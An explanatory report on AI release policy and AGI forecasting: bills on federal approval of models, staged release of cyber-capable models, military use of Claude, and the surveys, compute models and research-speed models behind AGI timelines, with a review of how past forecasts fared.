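Disclosure can slow a release indirectly. A company will find it harder to ignore its conditions for holding back a model once it has published them, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for Astra, but the company wrote that framework and judged for itself whether the safeguards were enough.

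The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would take the final decision away from the developer. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress should not let AI companies regulate themselves, as it let social media companies do. However, a company required to get approval before release could still use an unreleased model internally. The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would go further and put government evaluators inside the companies.

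Congress has moved away from overriding the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have replaced state AI laws and given the federal government power to block models. None of the three bills that Transformer compares would override a stronger state law. If one passed, a developer might need federal approval and still have to meet the rules in New York, California and Illinois.

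### Whether armed forces get it first

In the best-documented case in 2026, armed forces did not get a powerful technology years before civilians, contrary to what many people expect. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that a human makes the final decision.

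The public had been using Claude models since 2023, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only weeks before the war. Public reports do not establish which version Maven ran, so the military version may have been better or worse than the one on sale. Anthropic also makes Claude Gov models, which only American national security agencies can use, in classified settings. It built them for those agencies' needs, which does not necessarily make them more capable in general.

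Later models reached government and civilian customers at about the same time. Fable 5.1 was on public sale by 1 September, and FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that it was also on Anthropic's platform for government by 9 September. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time but still sold to other customers, which makes it quite different from a state weapons laboratory.

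Under the June order, government agencies can test a new model before the trusted partners, and the NSA, which runs the classified benchmarks, is part of the Defense Department. Armed forces can also connect a model to secret intelligence and use it for purposes that are forbidden to civilians. The public evidence suggests that agencies see new models weeks earlier. It gives no sign of a general-purpose system years ahead of the commercial ones, though a secret programme would leave little public evidence.

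### Time for defenders and the cost of waiting

The main argument for staged release is that defenders need to repair their software before attackers get the same tools. The independent developer Simon Willison thought Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview was necessary for this reason (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Flaws could by then be found faster than people could check them, report them to the software's maintainers, and get patches to users.

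The Glasswing partners had a substantial head start. The first partners had Mythos-level ability for 211 days before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and those who joined on 2 June had it for up to 155 days, minus any time lost to the export controls. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Patches to widely used software also protect people who never use the model.

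But about 200 organisations had access in June, and Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need it. Even if only 200,000 needed it, the programme had reached one in a thousand of them. A small hospital had to rely on its suppliers to find the flaws that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that government-controlled access "keeps the best tools from users", including those who defend networks.

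Restricted access also favours firms that are already powerful. The Glasswing partners include some of the richest companies in the world, and they can use a model that finds flaws for many other things. When officials approve customers one by one, as with GPT-5.6, a firm with good connections in Washington may get a new model before its competitors. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

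Delay also harms people, particularly in medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who wants development to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A filter that blocks questions about biology could hold up a researcher working on such a cure. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists reduces these delays, but only for those who apply and pass.

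The case for restriction is strongest when it briefly delays access to a specific dangerous ability and defenders use that time to patch their systems. The case weakens once an open-weight model offers the same ability, because attackers can use that model while the restrictions still burden everyone else. For most civilian work, waiting two or three months for a filtered model is a modest delay compared with the years that firms may take to reorganise. A long pause on all new models would harm the public much more, especially if the developer kept using them itself.

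## What forecasters expect and when

A prediction of AGI by 2033 may refer to any of four successive events: a system becomes able to do the work, does it more cheaply than people, goes on sale to the public, and becomes part of everyday life. Most published dates are for the first event, and a few combine it with the second.

### The survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a smaller survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. The 2023 group gave a much later 50% date, 2116, for machines being able to take over every occupation.

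AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published the wording of both questions in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It asked respondents when unaided machines could do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both dates therefore combine ability with cost, and neither is a forecast of when anyone will use the machines. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as requiring deployment, although respondents were told to disregard deployment.

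The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual had to contradict themselves. With groups this large, most of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were asked. Before answering, people asked about occupations had to consider particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

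Smaller changes to the question also affect forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, while others gave the chance within a fixed number of years. The second group's answers implied later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes can move the result by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The published date also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each person gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's points, then merge thousands of curves into one. Suppose one researcher sees a 50% chance by 2035 and 90% by 2045, and another sees 10% by 2045 and 50% by 2100. Averaging their 50% dates gives 2068. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2045, because (90% + 10%)/2 =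 50%. AI Impacts averaged probabilities, which gives confident early forecasters a strong influence on the middle of the curve.

### Panels and prediction sites

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert thought AI would matter about as much by 2040 as the most important technology of a century, such as electricity.

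In one of the panel's most quoted results, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. "Rapid" means that AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The figure can't be read simply as a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that most of the panel would choose a slower description, but that 23% would disagree, would also answer 23%. It reflects both how fast the experts expect AI to progress and how much they expect the panel to disagree.

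Questions about measured abilities are clearer. In June 2026 the panel forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' answer was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. Even the superforecasters may have been too cautious. A model had reached three hours at that success rate in April. If the figure doubles every 3.6 months, like METR's main time horizon, it takes only

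3.6 × log₂(8/3) ≈ 5 months

to reach eight hours.

Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. To settle the site's main AGI question, a single system must survive two hours of questioning by judges trying to expose it as a machine, average at least 90% on a broad exam, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a complicated model car. Its makers must announce it publicly but need not sell it.

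Several models had scored over 86% on the exam by 2024, so the date now depends mainly on the tests involving the judges and the car. A system that did most office work could still fail because it couldn't handle physical objects well enough. In other respects the tests are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, since none of them requires a long project or a paying client. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting sites probably give earlier dates than surveys because their questions need checkable criteria.

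Prediction sites have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions and react to news faster than yearly surveys. It is less clear whether they can predict unprecedented events as well. In real-money markets, a bet on the 2030s also ties up the stake for years. Few people trade on such questions, so one rich participant can move the price.

### Turning computing power into dates

A compute-based forecast needs an estimate of how much computing a system takes to train and a forecast of how much a developer will be able to afford. For the second, Cotra in effect multiplied

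spending × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The chance that a transformative system is affordable by a given year is then the chance that its requirement is below that product.

Cotra assumed in 2020 that spending on the largest run would double every two years, and that the price of computing and the amount needed would each halve about every two and a half. The affordable run, measured by 2020 methods, would then grow by a factor of

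2^(1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5) = 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5

a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 2.6 years. Suppose a developer could afford the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. Reaching Cotra's median requirement of 10³⁵ takes eight tenfold increases, or about 20 years, which leads to the mid-2040s. Cotra's full calculation limited spending to a share of the economy and gave a median of about 2050.

Progress since then has been much faster. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year. At that rate, the same eight tenfold increases would take eight years and end in 2033. In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues cite later updates of these models that give dates around 2030. Most of this shift does not depend on revised estimates of how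 much computation intelligence requires.

Faster growth also makes errors in the estimated requirement matter less. If the true requirement were 10,000 times higher or lower, the date would move by about ten years at Cotra's original rate but only four at the newer one. The greater risk is that growth slows, since investment cannot rise 2.5-fold a year forever.

Davidson's model adds a feedback loop, in which even larger training runs become affordable as AI does more of the research. He estimated that going from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would require runs 10,000 times larger. If runs grew tenfold a year, that would take four years without help from AI. With that help, he thought there was an even chance it would take less than three years.

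The answer depends mostly on how easily AI can replace researchers, which Davidson had to guess. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated either model or tried hard to find its flaws.

### Turning research speed into dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts three milestones inside a leading AI developer. The first, the Automated Coder, arrives when the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

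In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the date of the first milestone came from METR's time horizons. The forecasters chose a horizon that they thought an Automated Coder would need, then estimated when models would reach it. They also had to decide whether each doubling would be easier than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

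3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 3.6/0.1 = 36 months.

If doublings sped up at the assumed rate, the horizon would become infinite in three years, whereas with steady doubling it never would. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this assumption about doubling could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters instead of 33 and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

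In August 2026 the forecasters began to rely more on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple version. If uplift is now *u* and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches 20, the level chosen for an Automated Coder, is

*d* × log₂(19/(*u* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast (*u* = 2) and that the doubling time (*d*) is five months. These values give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. If AI currently speeds up programmers by only 20%, the wait is 33 months. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after a correction, the wait is 15 months.

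The group also extrapolated from company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from revenue, uplift and time horizons. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three methods. The group also concedes in the update that it may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then led forecasters to expect much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if Anthropic was progressing twice as fast and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They published several estimates on 10 November.

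| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
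| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will exist before 2028.

The earliest date in the table comes from the least reliable method. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different parameters. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the model had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The method keeps only the runs that match this speedup, so it relies on a small share of the simulations from a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and list possible faults in the model without settling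 on one.

Most of the estimates also depend on information from or about a single company. If AI's share of the acceleration were 44%, as in the earlier illustration of Tadepalli's argument, its speedup would be about 1.4 times (2^0.44), much closer to what the group had expected. METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November, so AI would have to improve at judgement very quickly to surpass the best professionals before 2028.

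The AI Futures Project has changed its dates often. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent revision is honest, but plans that depend on the exact year cannot rely on a median that moves by a year or more in a few months.

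### What developers are aiming for

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target for the company's own staff, and OpenAI could meet it without selling anything new to the public.

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei has described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction testable and judged it unlikely to come true. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years, which moved the end of the predicted period to early 2028.

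Developers know things outsiders do not, such as how their unreleased models perform, but predicting early dates also helps them raise money and recruit. Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders on AI often make the boldest predictions, so the spending is not independent evidence for the dates. A company may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will build general-purpose AI first.

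Other forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants an international agreement to slow development, and early dates make one seem more urgent. Yann LeCun, who has proposed a rival design to today's language models, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and might take much longer. Even so, Lifland and colleagues, who fear the outcome, now expect an automated researcher a little sooner than OpenAI plans to build one.

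### How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to check forecasts for 2047, but the target dates of many shorter-range forecasts made since 2020 have passed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of these with what happened. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) covers famous public predictions. The table combines both sources.

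| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Time horizon of three hours at 80% success (most panel members) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most panel members) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
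| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | 2025 | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human (Elon Musk) | End of 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce (Sam Altman) | 2025 | Missed |

Survey respondents and panelists mostly underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders overestimated it. Todd suggests that when leaders promised something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

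The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, the month before, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as one of these was about 2054. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. Even Todd, who expects AGI sooner than most people do, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

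Todd's explanation is that progress sped up in 2024 and many forecasters, including him, expected it to slow towards the older trend. He had also misread benchmark scores. When scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks smaller. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

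AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, but it was more accurate than most forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The August update raised this to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and chose which measures to include, but they published the scenario's errors, such as predicting that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

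Neither collection of scores is a fair sample. The AI Forecast Ledger covers the most prominent predictions, and only five of its 11 had reached their deadlines by September 2026. One of those five, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. Many of Todd's examples are benchmarks, which developers try to beat. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment so far. They seem to have underestimated what AI could do more than how quickly it would change the economy.

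This is not a reason to move every date forward, because forecasters learn from their mistakes. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected them in late 2025. Forecasters may also still be following an older habit. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence, from a limited set of predictions, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The 2023 survey's date, 24 years ahead, fits that pattern.

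### Price, access and everyday use

The forecasts above give no separate date for when AGI-level work will cost less than a person's wage. The AI Impacts survey came closest, but its questions combined quality and cost, so the answers do not show how long respondents expect a capable system to remain too expensive. The AI Futures Project's milestones describe what a rich developer would choose to use, which may cost far more than an ordinary firm could afford.

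Genewein and colleagues offer a projection instead. They expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year, through better chips and more efficient algorithms. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost

$1 billion / 4⁶ ≈ $244,000

in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. At that rate, Ord's $10,000-an-hour system would reach $10 in about five years, rather than three or four. The projection covers computing only, so it leaves out the developer's profit and the cost of checking the work. It also says little about newer systems, which may need much more computing than today's.

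Forecasters have paid even less attention to public access. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a panel's forecasts of when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The American controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 arguably already count as such a restriction. Customers can't work out from the date of the first restriction how long a typical model will stay inside the company that built it, and a developer can hold a model back without a government order.

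Some forecasts address everyday use, but they cover AI in general. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the panel's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to provide daily companionship for about 15% of adults. If Todd's figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 measures the same thing as the 18%, reaching 18% five years later requires growth of only about 26% a year. The experts guessed too low for 2025, so 18% may also be too low.

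Even 18% would be a modest change in what people produce. If people still get about a quarter more done while using AI, as the earlier estimate implied, productivity would rise by

18% × 25% = 4.5%

in total, not counting what unattended agents produce. A better question for civilian readiness would be what share of households and small firms leave a whole job to AI each week and accept the result without redoing it.
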